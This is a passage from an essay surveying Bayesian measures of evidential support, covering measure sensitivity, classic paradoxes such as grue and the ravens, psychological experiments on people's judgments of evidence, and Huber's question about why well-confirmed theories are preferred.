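The order can't affect the result, so b(1 − a) = 1 − a, and b must be 1. But then E₂ doesn't count against H after all. So under Z, two witnesses who contradict each other can never have independent effects on H, even if they have never met.

A defender of Z can say that deductive logic provides no model for such cases, since no true premises could both prove and refute the same claim. Z would then measure the strength of one argument at a time. That is a coherent purpose for a measure, but a court that hears witnesses for both sides also has to combine their testimony, and the likelihood ratio is much better for that.

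## Which arguments depend on the measure, and whether one must win

None of these measures has passed every test, and the choice between them matters because many of the conclusions Bayesians draw about scientific reasoning hold under only some of them. In his 1999 survey, Fitelson checked seven well-known arguments against d, r, l and Carnap's relevance measure, and found that each argument is valid under some relevance measures and invalid under others. He called this the problem of measure sensitivity. Each argument has an unstated premise that the correct measure has a certain mathematical property.

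### Popper and Miller against induction

In 1983, Karl Popper and David Miller argued that evidence never gives a hypothesis support beyond what deductive logic provides. For any evidence E, a hypothesis H is equivalent to the conjunction of "H or E" and "H or ¬E". E entails the first. Popper and Miller held that the second is the part of H that goes beyond E, and E lowers its probability unless E proves H. So if the support for H is the sum of the support for its two parts, any positive support comes from the part that E entails.

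Donald Gillies's 1986 version states the premise about addition explicitly:

c(H, E) = c(H or E, E) + c(H or ¬E, E).

Suppose someone rolls a fair die, H is "six", and E is "even". Then "H or E" is "even", and "H or ¬E" is "six or odd".

| Hypothesis, given an even roll | d | P(H\|E)/P(H), for r | Likelihood ratio, for l | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Six" | 1/6 | 2 | 2.5 | .43 |
| "Even" | 1/2 | 2 | infinite | 1 |
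| "Six or odd" | −1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −.60 |

Under d the scores of the two parts add up to the score of "six", since 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. This holds for any example, because the priors of the two parts add up to 1 + P(H) and their posteriors to 1 + P(H|E). Under l the scores don't add up, because "even" has an infinite score and adding the logarithm of 1/4 leaves it infinite, while "six" scores only the logarithm of 2.5. Under r the scores of the two parts cancel, so "six" would have no support if they added up to its score. Someone who measures support by l can therefore accept all the probabilities in this example and still reject Popper and Miller's conclusion.

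The sign of each score is the same on every relevance measure, so an even roll counts against "six or odd" whichever one is used. But a Bayesian who uses d can still deny that "six or odd" is the part of "six" that goes beyond the evidence, and has good reason to, because accepting this would mean giving up inductive support altogether. So the fact that this argument works only with d or a measure like it is hardly a reason to favour d.

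### Irrelevant conjunction and grue

Adding an unrelated claim X to H doesn't stop E from supporting the conjunction, as the earlier raffle example showed. Glymour's example of such a conjunction is quantum mechanics plus the principle that the president of the Mormon church is infallible. Bayesians accept that evidence for quantum mechanics supports this conjunction, but they deny that the support passes to the principle about the president. They add that the conjunction gets less support than quantum mechanics alone, though how much less depends on the measure.

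Roger Rosenkrantz's solution relies on a strong property. If H entails E, then

c(H and X, E) = P(X|H) × c(H, E).

John Earman's requires only that c(H and X, E) be lower than c(H, E).

The measure d has the strong property because, when H entails E, it equals P(H) × [1/P(E) − 1], and adding X multiplies P(H) by P(X|H). The measure l has only the weak property. H and the conjunction of H and X both make E certain, but l is lower for the conjunction because E is more probable if the conjunction is false than if H is false. This is because the conjunction can be false while H is true, and E is then still certain. In the raffle example, d fell exactly a hundredfold, while the likelihood ratio stayed above 2. The measure r has neither property, which was one of the objections to it.

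According to Brössel's *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, this is supposed to explain our intuitions because the conjunction gets so little support that many people feel it gets none. That works for d in the raffle example, where the conjunction scores .002, but not for l, since evidence that doubles the odds of a hypothesis is not negligible. Earman's property guarantees that support falls, but not that it falls as far as the explanation requires.

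Nelson Goodman's grue paradox also involves two hypotheses that entail the same evidence. An object is grue if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. This evidence seems to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the first implies that emeralds nobody examines before 2100 are green and the second implies that they are blue.

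Ellery Eells's solution relies on the priors. In the simplest case, where both hypotheses entail the evidence, it requires a measure that gives more support to the hypothesis with the higher prior. Suppose the green hypothesis has a prior of .3, the grue hypothesis a prior of .003, and the evidence a probability of .5. Then d is .3 for green and .003 for grue, and the likelihood ratios are 3.5 and about 2.01. But r gives both hypotheses equal support, because the evidence doubles the probability of each, so the solution fails on that measure.

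A defender of r can reply that green was a hundred times as probable as grue before the evidence and still is afterwards, so the evidence has not helped us choose between them. That seems right, and it suggests that d and l don't add much to the solution. The solution depends mostly on whatever justifies the lower prior for grue, and no measure of support can provide that justification.

### Ravens and varied evidence

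The hypothesis that all ravens are black is true in exactly the same cases as the hypothesis that whatever isn't black isn't a raven. A white shoe is an instance of the second hypothesis, so it seems to support the first, even though looking at shoes is an absurd way to study birds. Bayesians usually answer that the shoe does support the hypothesis, but much less than a black raven does. Paul Horwich's version of this answer requires that evidence which gives a hypothesis a higher posterior probability also gives it more support.

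Suppose that we pick an object at random, that one object in 1,000 is a raven, and that 90% of objects are not black, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis has a prior of .5, and if it is false, a tenth of ravens are not black. (The numbers are invented.)

| | A black raven | A non-black non-raven |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the hypothesis is true | .001 | .9 |
| Probability if it is false | .0009 | .8999 |
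| Posterior | .526 | .50003 |
| d | .026 | .00003 |
| P(H\|E)/P(H), for r | 1.053 | 1.00006 |
| Likelihood ratio, for l | 1.11 | 1.0001 |
| Carnap's relevance measure | .000025 | .000025 |

Horwich's solution works under d, r and l. But under Carnap's relevance measure, the shoe supports H exactly as much as the raven does. That measure equals P(H)P(¬H) times the difference between the likelihoods, and the difference is .0001 in both columns.

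The solution also depends on assumptions about the world that are unrelated to the measure. In *Confirmation*, Hájek and Joyce repeat Good's example of a population of 1,000 birds. It contains either 950 ravens, 949 of them black, or only 10 ravens, all black. If these two possibilities are equally probable and a randomly chosen bird is a black raven, the probability that all the ravens are black falls from .50 to about .01. The black raven then counts against the hypothesis on every relevance measure.

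Horwich's explanation of why varied evidence is valuable relies on the same property. Suppose a theory with a prior probability of .2 entails the results of ten experiments on copper and of ten experiments on ten different metals. The copper results have a prior probability of .8, because many rival theories predict them too, and the varied results have one of .4. The copper results would raise the theory's probability to .25, and the varied results would raise it to .50. All the measures, including Carnap's, favour the varied results here, because they all favour the less probable of two pieces of evidence that a hypothesis entails. The choice of measure affects this explanation only when the theory makes its predictions less than certain.

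The next table shows which measures have the properties that these arguments require.

| Required property | d | r | l and F | s | Carnap's relevance measure | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillies: support for the two parts adds up | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Rosenkrantz: support falls in proportion to P(X\|H) | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Earman: support falls when X is added | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
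| Eells: the more probable hypothesis gains more | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Horwich: a higher posterior means more support | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Only d has all five. Fitelson concluded that many of the arguments he examined are valid only if d is preferable to its rivals. He found compelling reasons to prefer d to r but, like Rosenkrantz before him, none to prefer d to l. The table itself gives only weak support for d over l. Of the two rows that separate them, the first belongs to an argument with an unwelcome conclusion, and the second requires an exact proportion, which nobody's intuitions about irrelevant claims are precise enough to support.

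### Brössel's impossible combination

Fitelson's survey left open whether Bayesians could adopt d and keep all the arguments. In 2013, Brössel showed that they could not. He considered nine measures and added two arguments that Fitelson had not covered. Fitelson's own later argument that confirmation theory should extend deductive logic requires logicality. Huber's argument that incremental confirmation leads us to informative true theories requires a condition he calls *continuity*. This says that if one hypothesis is more informative than another by some margin, it must get more support once their posteriors are close enough. Huber measures informativeness by P(¬H), so the less probable a hypothesis is beforehand, the more informative it is.

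No measure can satisfy both logicality and continuity. In the earlier example of a die that shows a six, logicality requires "even" and "at least two" to have the same maximum score. Both have a posterior of 1, but "even" is more informative because its prior is lower (1/2 rather than 5/6), so continuity requires it to score higher. Of Brössel's nine measures, l, F and Z satisfy logicality and fail continuity, while the other six do the reverse.

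Z also fails one of Brössel's conditions on irrelevant conjunction, which extends Earman's idea to evidence against a hypothesis. The condition requires such evidence to count less strongly against the conjunction of H and an irrelevant X than against H alone. Z gives both the same score, which looked like an advantage when a theorist's prediction had failed. Brössel doesn't treat the violation as decisive.

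Brössel sees no reason here to abandon Bayesian confirmation theory, but he thinks any solution will require large changes to it. Those who want a single measure must give up an argument. If they choose d, they lose the extension of deductive logic, and if they choose l or F, they lose Huber's argument. Brössel finds the alternative, accepting more than one measure, very attractive.

The result is not very alarming, because it comes from a single conflict between two conditions. Under logicality all proofs give equal support, while under continuity a proof gives more support when its conclusion is more surprising. This is close to the old dispute between l and d about whether the prior should matter, and anyone who has taken a side has already given up one of the two conditions.

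### One measure or several

Monists hold that only one measure is correct, up to ordinal equivalence. Milne takes this view in defending r, and Eells and Fitelson regard the large number of measures as a problem because many arguments depend on which one is used. If philosophers may pick a measure to suit the argument, Gillies can use d to show that induction is impossible, a critic can use l to block him, and neither has made a mistake. Principles such as "varied evidence supports a theory more" would then be true or false depending on the measure. Monists want "more support" to have a fixed meaning so that such arguments can establish something.

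Pluralists reply that each formula already has a fixed meaning. Gillies proved a theorem about differences between probabilities, and the critic correctly pointed out that it doesn't hold for likelihood ratios. They disagree only if both claim to describe the one true degree of support. Brössel quotes a fitting remark by Carnap that scientists have often argued fiercely over rival definitions, only to discover that they were defining different concepts, each of them useful.

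In an example from Hájek and Joyce, Ellen is a randomly chosen citizen of a town of 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists, and the hypothesis is that she isn't a Buddhist. Learning that she is a Baptist, or that she is a Catholic, would prove the hypothesis and raise its probability from .992 to 1, so d is .008 for both. But s is .80 for "Baptist" and .008 for "Catholic", because if Ellen weren't a Baptist she would probably be a Buddhist, whereas if she weren't a Catholic she would almost certainly be a Baptist. According to Hájek and Joyce, d measures how much each fact would add to the total evidence, and s measures how much the present evidence depends on it. Joyce wrote in 1999 that between d and s "there is no choice to be made", and Roche quotes the passage with approval.

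A monist can accept both quantities and still say that only the first is a degree of support. The example also doesn't help with the main dispute, because d, r and l all treat "Baptist" and "Catholic" as equally good evidence. To defend both d and l, a pluralist needs cases like the bettor, who wants to know how much the price of a ticket should change, and the laboratory, which wants to report how good its test is regardless of the prior. Those cases are more convincing because the bettor and the laboratory would each be badly served by the other's measure.

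Pluralism also needs limits. Hájek and Joyce obtain eight measures by choosing whether to compare P(H|E) with P(H) or with P(H|¬E), whether to use probabilities or odds, and whether to subtract or divide. Brössel asks pluralists to show that an adequate theory requires at least two measures, and to provide criteria for excluding the rest.

Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, supplies one such criterion. He first considers whether Bayesians could ignore measures of support. They could, for example, explain the value of varied evidence without a measure, by showing that it brings people with different priors into agreement. But scientists can't record everything, so a theory of evidence should specify which details they can leave out. If a detail makes no difference to H, the evidence should support H equally with or without it.

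Steel judges whether a detail matters by whether it could change a decision. Suppose two pieces of evidence would give H the same posterior. When a decision depends on whether H is true, the evidence affects the expected value of each option only through that posterior. Learning one piece instead of the other therefore can't change the decision, and Steel concludes that they support H equally.

This excludes s, Carnap's relevance measure, and Nozick's P(E|H) − P(E|¬H). Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads two times in three. Three tosses give heads, heads, tails. The probability that the coin is biased rises to .542 whether a scientist records the full sequence or only "two heads", but s is .05 for the full sequence and .07 for the count. A defender of s can object that P(H|¬E) matters to decisions when we are unsure of E. Steel answers that a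 proposition still in serious doubt isn't yet evidence.

The measures d, r and l all pass this test, and Steel thinks no general argument decides among them. His "restricted pluralism" allows r for some purposes despite its problem with irrelevant conjunction. An archaeologist who uses radiocarbon to date a site compares hypotheses such as "3,000 years old" and "3,001 years old". These hypotheses all assign a value to the same variable, so none consists of another plus an irrelevant claim, and the problem doesn't arise. It can arise when physicists compare large theories, and Steel thinks a Bayesian could reasonably reject r there.

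A monist who favours l has a good answer to this example. Vassend (2017), in *Foundations of Bayesian Instrumentalism*, points out that r and l are usually close when there are many hypotheses, and identical when the hypotheses are the values of a continuous variable. Excluding one date hardly changes the average probability of the evidence across dates, so P(E|¬H) is almost equal to P(E). If the evidence raises the probability of one date from .001 to .02, P(H|E)/P(H) is 20 and the likelihood ratio is about 20.4. The success of r in archaeology may therefore show only that r approximates l well there.

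Christensen gives a different reason to doubt that one measure must win. He compares evidential support with the financial support that an interest group gives to a political candidate. We could measure financial support by the amount of money, by the group's share of the candidate's funds, or by how badly the candidate would do without it. Suppose a union gives £1 million to a candidate who has £10 million, and £50,000 to another who has £60,000. The first gets more money, but the second depends on the union far more. Asking which of them the union "really" supports more seems pointless until we say what we want to know. Christensen suspects that how much E supports H is indeterminate in the same way, which would explain why people's intuitions favour d in some examples and r in others.

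The monist can reply that we can adopt a precise concept even when the everyday word is vague, as physicists did with temperature and "hot". But physicists had a single quantity that did most of what they wanted from the everyday concept, and the conflict between logicality and continuity suggests that no measure can do the same for support. Huber's treatment of Milne's proof also supports the pluralist, since small changes to the proof's conditions yield l instead of r. Restricted pluralism therefore seems the better position, provided that anyone who argues from degrees of support says which measure they use and why it suits the question.

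Some arguments fail even under pluralism. Roche adopts pluralism when he assesses Glass and McCartney's argument for the likelihood ratio, so their argument needed only one suitable meaning of "increase in probability" to work, but he found none.

### Is a ranking enough?

Monists and pluralists usually treat ordinally equivalent measures as the same measure. Fitelson says so explicitly, and Glass and McCartney recommend replacing l with F to avoid dividing by zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the emphasis on rankings by arguing that only a difference in ranking leads to opposite judgments about which hypothesis has more support, but it allows that a numerical scale can be useful in applications.

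Vassend argues that a ranking isn't enough for many philosophical uses of these measures. A threshold for a single score is no problem, because a likelihood ratio of 8 always corresponds to an F of .78. But a comparison of gaps depends on the scale. The gap between likelihood ratios of 100 and 1,000 is larger than the gap between 1 and 3 on l (2.3 against 1.1), but much smaller on F (.018 against .5).

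This affects two of the arguments in Fitelson's survey. Gillies's equation holds for d but not for the cube of d, although both rank cases the same way. In the die example, the cube is about .005 for "six", but the cubes for the two parts add up to .088. So even if everyone agreed that d gives the right ranking, Gillies would still have to explain why we should use d itself.

The ravens are a more important case, because the usual solution is that a white shoe supports the hypothesis *much* less than a black raven does. In the example above, d is over 900 times as high for the raven. The hundredth root of d, with the minus sign kept when d is negative, ranks all cases exactly as d does, but it is .96 for the raven and .90 for the shoe. If ordinally equivalent measures are interchangeable, we can say that the shoe gives less support but not that it gives much less. Vassend thinks a proper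 solution has to establish that it gives much less, since it seems absurd that the shoe should matter noticeably at all.

Averages raise the same difficulty, as when l and F favoured different experiments. Good used l to choose experiments, and Brössel and Huber later used F to illustrate the same idea. The two measures can recommend different experiments even though they always rank single pieces of evidence the same way. Two scales are sure to rank averages alike if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, as Fahrenheit is of Celsius. That isn't true of l and F, and the main reason to choose l is that it is additive.

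An obvious objection is that nobody's beliefs are precise enough to give the gaps between degrees of support a definite size, since it is doubtful that people even have exact probabilities. Vassend answers that the requirement is conditional. If you want to average scores, or to call one much higher than another, you need a scale on which differences are meaningful. He compares this with the argument that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability if you want to bet on them without risking a sure loss. That argument doesn't imply that everyone has exact degrees of belief about everything. Someone who only wants to know which of two clues is stronger can use either l or F.

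## What people's judgments of evidence agree with

Defenders of the rival measures often appeal to intuitions about examples involving cards, dice or aircraft, but these intuitions usually come from philosophers who already know the measures. Psychologists have asked people with no stake in the dispute to judge evidence, and have compared their answers with the values the formulas give.

### Two urns

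In 2007, Katya Tentori and three colleagues published an experiment with two urns of 40 balls each. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. For each of the 26 participants, the experimenters secretly picked one of the urns at random. Ten draws without replacement followed. After each draw, the participant judged its impact on the hypothesis that the urn was A and on the hypothesis that it was B.

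F predicted these judgments better than d, Carnap's relevance measure and Nozick's P(E|H) − P(E|¬H). Crupi and colleagues then tested Z and several other measures on the same data. For each measure, they correlated each participant's ten judgments with the measure's ten values and averaged the 26 correlations.

| Measure | Hypothesis: urn A | Hypothesis: urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | .756 | .775 |
| F | .740 | .754 |
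| Nozick's P(E\|H) − P(E\|¬H) | .730 | .745 |
| Mortimer's P(E\|H) − P(E) | .628 | .588 |
| P(H\|E)/P(H) − 1 | .619 | .557 |
| s | .594 | .613 |
| Carnap's relevance measure | .586 | .605 |
| d | .573 | .589 |
| 1 − P(¬H\|E)/P(¬H) | .549 | .631 |
| Posterior alone, P(H\|E) | .488 | .508 |

Z, F and Nozick's measure all matched participants' judgments reliably better than the posterior did, so participants were not just reporting how probable each urn had become. Z also reliably beat d for both urns. Its lead over F only just reached the 5% significance level for urn B and was not reliable for urn A. Its lead over Nozick's measure was also reliable only for urn B (p = .03, compared with p = .07 for urn A).

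Z predicted the judgments of 18 of the 26 participants better than F did, whichever urn the hypothesis named. If the two measures were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

### What the draws can separate

Each urn starts with a probability of 1/2, where Z equals F and d is exactly half of either. The first draw therefore can't separate the three measures, but later draws can. Suppose that the first three balls are black and the fourth is white:

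| Ball | Probability of urn A | d | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black | .50 to .67 | .17 | .33 | .33 |
| 2, black | .67 to .81 | .14 | .35 | .42 |
| 3, black | .81 to .90 | .09 | .37 | .48 |
| 4, white | .90 to .78 | −.12 | −.43 | −.13 |

As black balls accumulate, d falls while F and Z rise. The white ball then separates F from Z, because its F score is the same as if it had come first, while its Z score is much lower. How well the experiment separates the two measures therefore depends on which balls each participant saw. If black and white balls alternate, the probability stays closer to 1/2 and the measures differ less.

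F also hardly changes from one ball of a given colour to the next. Someone who gave every black ball one fixed positive score and every white ball one fixed negative score would match F almost perfectly, with a correlation above .99 for seven black balls and three white. Participants' actual average correlation was about .75, so they did something less regular, but they may still have relied largely on colour.

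Fixed scores of this kind could even come from someone who judges by d. Crupi and colleagues calculated the probabilities from the contents of the urns and the previous draws. A participant who judged by d but treated every ball as the first would give black balls about .17 and white balls about −.21. In the analysis, those scores would match F almost perfectly. So the low correlations for d may mean that people don't judge support by differences in probability, or that their probabilities changed less than the calculated ones.

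### Motorbikes, make-up and photographs of hands

One way around this difficulty is to use people's own probabilities. Mastropasqua (2009), in *Bayesian confirmation by uncertain evidence*, did so in two experiments at the University of Trento, in which the evidence itself was uncertain.

In the first, 33 participants imagined a random draw from 500 male and 500 female students. They then learned the probability that the chosen student was male (100%, 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 20% or 0%) and judged the impact of each value on four hypotheses: that the student owned a 10,000-euro motorbike, owned a 10,000-euro necklace, usually shaved, or usually wore eye make-up. Afterwards they estimated how many of the 500 men and 500 women fitted each description. Mastropasqua used these estimates and Jeffrey conditioning to calculate the probability of each hypothesis before and after the information.

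Suppose a participant thinks that 50 of the men and 5 of the women own such a motorbike. Learning that the student is 80% likely to be male raises the probability that the student owns one from .055 to .082. F is .21, but Z is only .03 because the hypothesis is still far from certain. If the same participant thinks that 5 of the men and 350 of the women wear eye make-up, the same information lowers the probability that the student wears it from .355 to .148. F is −.52 and Z is −.58. So the task can separate F from Z even though the probability of drawing a man always starts at 1/2.

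Participants got the direction of support wrong in only 17 of 924 judgments. The average correlation with their judgments was .913 for F, .903 for Z and .662 for the posterior.

In the second experiment, 34 new participants saw a photograph of the student's hand instead of a percentage. They guessed the student's sex, stated how confident they were, and then judged the same four hypotheses. Errors of direction rose to 63 in 952, but the correlations were much the same, at .902 for F, .893 for Z and .605 for the posterior.

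F's lead over Z was small but statistically reliable in both experiments, which reverses the order found with the urns. Mastropasqua concludes that the two are close competitors. Much of both correlations may come from getting the direction of support right, which every relevance measure does. Mastropasqua did not test d or r, so the experiments don't show that either would have done worse.

### Gloms and Fizos

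Rusconi, Marelli and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence Evaluation*, used unequal priors. Their participants imagined a planet with two kinds of creature, Gloms and Fizos, one making up 25% of the population and the other 75%. They learned how common a feature was in each group, asked a creature whether it had the feature, and rated the answer from −3 to 3. Each creature was a new case, so participants didn't have to keep track of earlier evidence.

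Suppose that 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos have gills, and the creature says it has gills. The measures score this answer, as evidence that it is a Glom, as follows:

| Share of Gloms | Posterior | d | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | .38 | .13 | .29 | .17 |
| 75% | .84 | .09 | .29 | .38 |

Rusconi and colleagues compared the measures by the Akaike information criterion, a score for how well each measure fits the data. Lower scores are better, and by a common rule of thumb, a measure that scores more than 10 points above the best one has essentially no support. The next table shows how many points above the best each measure scored. In the third experiment, which asked about both hypotheses together, the measures had no plus or minus sign to show direction.

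| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 95 | 92 | 102 |
| What they rated | How far the answer raised or lowered the plausibility of one hypothesis | How helpful it was for judging one hypothesis | How helpful it was for telling the two apart |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 28 | 8 | 3 |
| d | 43 | 13 | 14 |
| l | 37 | 19 | 18 |

A further experiment gave a less clear result. Participants judged how much the answer changed the plausibility that the creature was a Glom or that it was a Fizo, and Z matched their judgments about as well as two measures of the value of information did. Rusconi and colleagues think the wording may have confused people.

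These results favour Z more strongly than the urn results did, but they may have an explanation that doesn't involve Z. Z is higher than F when the prior is above 1/2 and lower when it is below. Someone who judged by the likelihood ratio but rated already probable hypotheses slightly higher would therefore produce ratings that look like Z. Participants also estimated the posterior probabilities, which might help to test this, but Rusconi and colleagues do not analyse those estimates in the paper.

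F fits the ratings much better than l, although both rank all cases the same way, so the difference in fit must come from their scales. The strongest answer in the experiment has a likelihood ratio of 39, or 15.9 decibans, while the next strongest has only 7 decibans. On F these two answers score .95 and .67, which are much easier to match with ratings that stop at 3. The poor fit of l therefore doesn't count against its ranking.

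Whether F or Z fits people's judgments better may also depend on scale. Crupi and colleagues allow Z to take a curved form that leaves its ranking unchanged, and they suggest that experiments could determine the best curve. One could do the same for F. Comparing only the rankings would better test which measure people's judgments follow.

A rating scale with fixed ends may also put d at a disadvantage. Rusconi and colleagues report that the seven-point scale in the urn experiment ran from "weakens my conviction extremely" to "strengthens my conviction extremely". These labels seem to describe a change in confidence, which is what d measures. But whatever the prior was, people may use the ends of the scale only for near-proof and near-refutation, which is where F and Z take their extreme values.

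In *Bayesian confirmation and commonsense notions of evidential strength*, Powell and Nair (2023) return to using people's own beliefs, calculating the rival measures from what participants report. They compare the results with commonsense notions of evidential strength and identify cases where the measures differ on how far someone's beliefs have moved.

### Which symmetries people respect

People's judgments of support violate commutativity for at least some arguments. In 1990, Daniel Osherson and colleagues studied arguments about unfamiliar properties of familiar animals, such as robins' use of serotonin as a neurotransmitter. Crupi and colleagues report that people did not generally find such an argument equally strong when its premise and conclusion were swapped. This counts against r and Carnap's relevance measure as descriptions of how people judge, but d, F and Z allow the difference.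 These arguments can't test commutativity for evidence *against* a hypothesis, where Z requires it.

Z, F and d all satisfy hypothesis symmetry. If participants had followed it exactly, each measure would have had the same correlation with their judgments for both urns. The correlations differ by only about .02, so participants seem to have followed it approximately.

People do less well when evidence symmetry fails. Rusconi and colleagues give the example of asking a new acquaintance, "Do you often organize parties?" If 60% of extroverts and 10% of introverts do, a "yes" multiplies the odds of extroversion by 6, while a "no" multiplies the odds of introversion by only 2.25. Several earlier studies with unfamiliar material found that people were fairly insensitive to such differences when they estimated probabilities from the answers.

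Sacchi, Rusconi and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of asymmetric questions on impression formation*, found that questions with answers of unequal strength affected people's impressions less than questions with equally strong answers. They suggest that people pay more attention to how common an answer is than to how much it reveals.

Some of people's errors may come from estimating probabilities rather than from judging evidence. Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016), in *Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence*, asked people to judge both probability and the impact of evidence on the same material. Judgments of impact were more accurate and more consistent over time, and they predicted the direction of people's errors about probability. This suggests that people don't judge impact by comparing two estimated probabilities. We can't use these results to decide which measure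 is correct, though, because we need a measure to assess the accuracy of impact judgments.

### Does agreement with people count?

Crupi and colleagues distinguish whether a measure is a sound analysis of support from whether it describes how people judge support. They claim only that Z may capture the pattern in people's judgments, not that people calculate Z mentally. Yet they cite both the experiment and Z's relation to deductive logic as grounds for preferring Z.

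There is a good argument for counting the experiments as evidence about the concept. Eells and Fitelson address their seven of spades example to readers with no particular measure in mind, and the participants in these studies are people like that. Kemeny and Oppenheim also said they were trying to capture an intuitive concept. If that is a measure's purpose, it is hard to see why a philosopher's reaction to an example should count but the reactions of 26 other people should not.

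The argument against relying on these judgments is that people make mistakes. They often break the rules of probability, and we don't revise the rules to fit. Likewise, if people treat "yes" and "no" as equally informative when one is much stronger evidence, that is no reason to accept evidence symmetry.

Lay judgment may also conflict with every measure. All the measures assume formality, the earlier condition that support depends only on the probabilities of H, E and their combinations. Tentori, Crupi and Osherson showed experimentally in *Determinants of confirmation* (2007) that people sometimes violate this assumption, and found in *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation* that they do so even within a single subject matter. Second-order probability is uncertainty about a probability. For example, a ball from an urn known to be half black and a ball from an urn of unknown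 mixture may each have a probability of 1/2 of being black, but we are less sure of that figure for the second urn. If lay judgment were the final standard, these violations would refute Z and F as well as d.

A more moderate view is that people's judgments are evidence about what "support" ordinarily means, and that this evidence is better for large differences than for small ones. The judgments are fairly good evidence that people distinguish the impact of evidence from the posterior probability, but much weaker evidence for choosing between F and Z. The average correlations for these two measures differ by about .02 for the urns and by about .01 in the opposite direction in Mastropasqua's experiments.

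The data are harder to reconcile with the view that d measures what people ordinarily mean by support, because d matched people's judgments clearly less well than Z in both the urn and imaginary-planet experiments.

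## Huber's question: why prefer well-confirmed theories?

We can also choose between measures by asking what confirmation is for. Huber (2005), in *What Is the Point of Confirmation?*, asks why anyone should stick to well-confirmed theories. If confirmation serves a goal, we can check which measures serve it, without relying on intuitions about cards or experiments with urns.

### Convergence to the truth

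For absolute confirmation, Huber gives the traditional answer that science aims at true theories, and that in the long run the true theories are the ones whose posteriors approach 1. The second claim is based on a theorem from Gaifman and Snir's *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982).

Suppose we learn one by one whether each sentence in an endless list of simple sentences is true. If the list is "separating", the posterior probability of every hypothesis we can state in the same language almost surely tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false.

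A list is separating if, for any two possible worlds, it includes a sentence that is true in one and false in the other. For an endless series of coin tosses, "toss 1 lands heads", "toss 2 lands heads" and so on make a separating list, because two different series must differ at some toss. A list that covers only the even-numbered tosses isn't separating, and we might never learn from it whether all the odd-numbered tosses land heads.

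"Almost surely" means with probability 1, which leaves room for exceptions. Suppose Ann gives probability .1 to a coin's landing heads every time and .9 to its being fair. After ten heads, her probability for endless heads is .99, and a single tail would reduce it to 0. Suppose instead that the first toss lands tails and every later toss lands heads. The hypothesis "only finitely many tosses land tails" is then true. But the first toss makes Ann certain that the coin is fair, and a fair coin has probability 0 of landing heads on every later toss, so her posterior for this true hypothesis drops to 0 and stays there.

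This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Ann's prior gave probability zero to every series of this kind. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* uses the term "failure set" for the worlds in which a Bayesian's posterior for a hypothesis doesn't converge to the truth, and explains that she always gives this set probability zero. The guarantee therefore comes from her own prior. Gaifman and Snir acknowledge this when they call the theorem an "inner justification", like the law of large numbers, and they don't claim that it justifies the prior itself. They also can't estimate how long convergence will take without further assumptions.

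Gaifman and Snir also prove that if two people give probability zero to the same things, the largest gap between their posteriors, over all hypotheses, almost surely shrinks to zero. They regard giving zero to a consistent claim as a kind of dogmatism, because no evidence can change it. Two people will therefore almost surely come to agree if neither is dogmatic about something the other takes seriously.

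Ann could avoid her mistake with a less dogmatic prior, but no prior avoids every such mistake. Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that convergence theorems are a liability for Bayesians because they make a kind of arrogance compulsory. Every Bayesian must be certain that she will converge to the truth, although she would always fail to do so on infinitely many data sequences. Belot adds that Bayesians who are open-minded in a certain sense fail to converge to the truth on *typical* sequences.

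*Pride and Probability* explains that "typical" here has a topological meaning, which differs from "highly probable". We can picture it as a game in which two players take turns extending a series of tosses, each adding as many as they like. A property is typical if the second player can always ensure that the finished series has it. Suppose that, whatever data a Bayesian has seen, some further data would raise her posterior for H above .6 and other data would lower it below .4. The second player can then make the Bayesian's posterior swing back and forth for ever.

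Bayesians can answer that probability, not topology, is the right guide to what they should expect. They can also give up one of the theorem's assumptions, countable additivity, by which the probabilities of infinitely many incompatible claims add up to the probability that one of them is true. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, discuss a similar theorem by Joseph Doob that also relies on countable additivity. In any case, convergence is a limited answer to Huber's question, because it gives Ann no reason to trust high posteriors unless she already trusts her prior.

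Another limitation, Huber notes, is that the theorem doesn't apply to theories with theoretical terms that appear in no data sentence. If our data consist only of pointer readings, for example, two worlds could agree on every reading and differ about electrons, so the data wouldn't be separating. Huber adds that this problem disappears if the goal is a theory that gets all the observations right, whether or not it is true.

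### Why truth is not enough

If truth were the only goal, we would not need incremental confirmation, because posteriors already lead us to the truth. All relevance measures also separate true theories from false ones in the long run. Their scores eventually stay positive for true theories and negative for false ones, because the posterior of a true theory eventually stays above its prior and that of a false theory stays below. This long-run behavior gives us no reason to prefer one relevance measure to another, or any of them to the posterior.

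Truth is also too easy to achieve to be the only aim. "Either it will rain tomorrow or it won't" is certainly true, but nobody wants science to consist of such claims. If one theory entails another, the entailed theory is at least as probable, so a scientist who wanted only high probabilities would claim as little as possible.

Huber's *The Logic of Confirmation and Theory Assessment* describes two conflicting goals. We want theories to be true, because we want to know what is going on in the world, and informative, because we want to know as much as possible about it. A theory is more informative the more possibilities it excludes, but each possibility it excludes is another way for it to be wrong.

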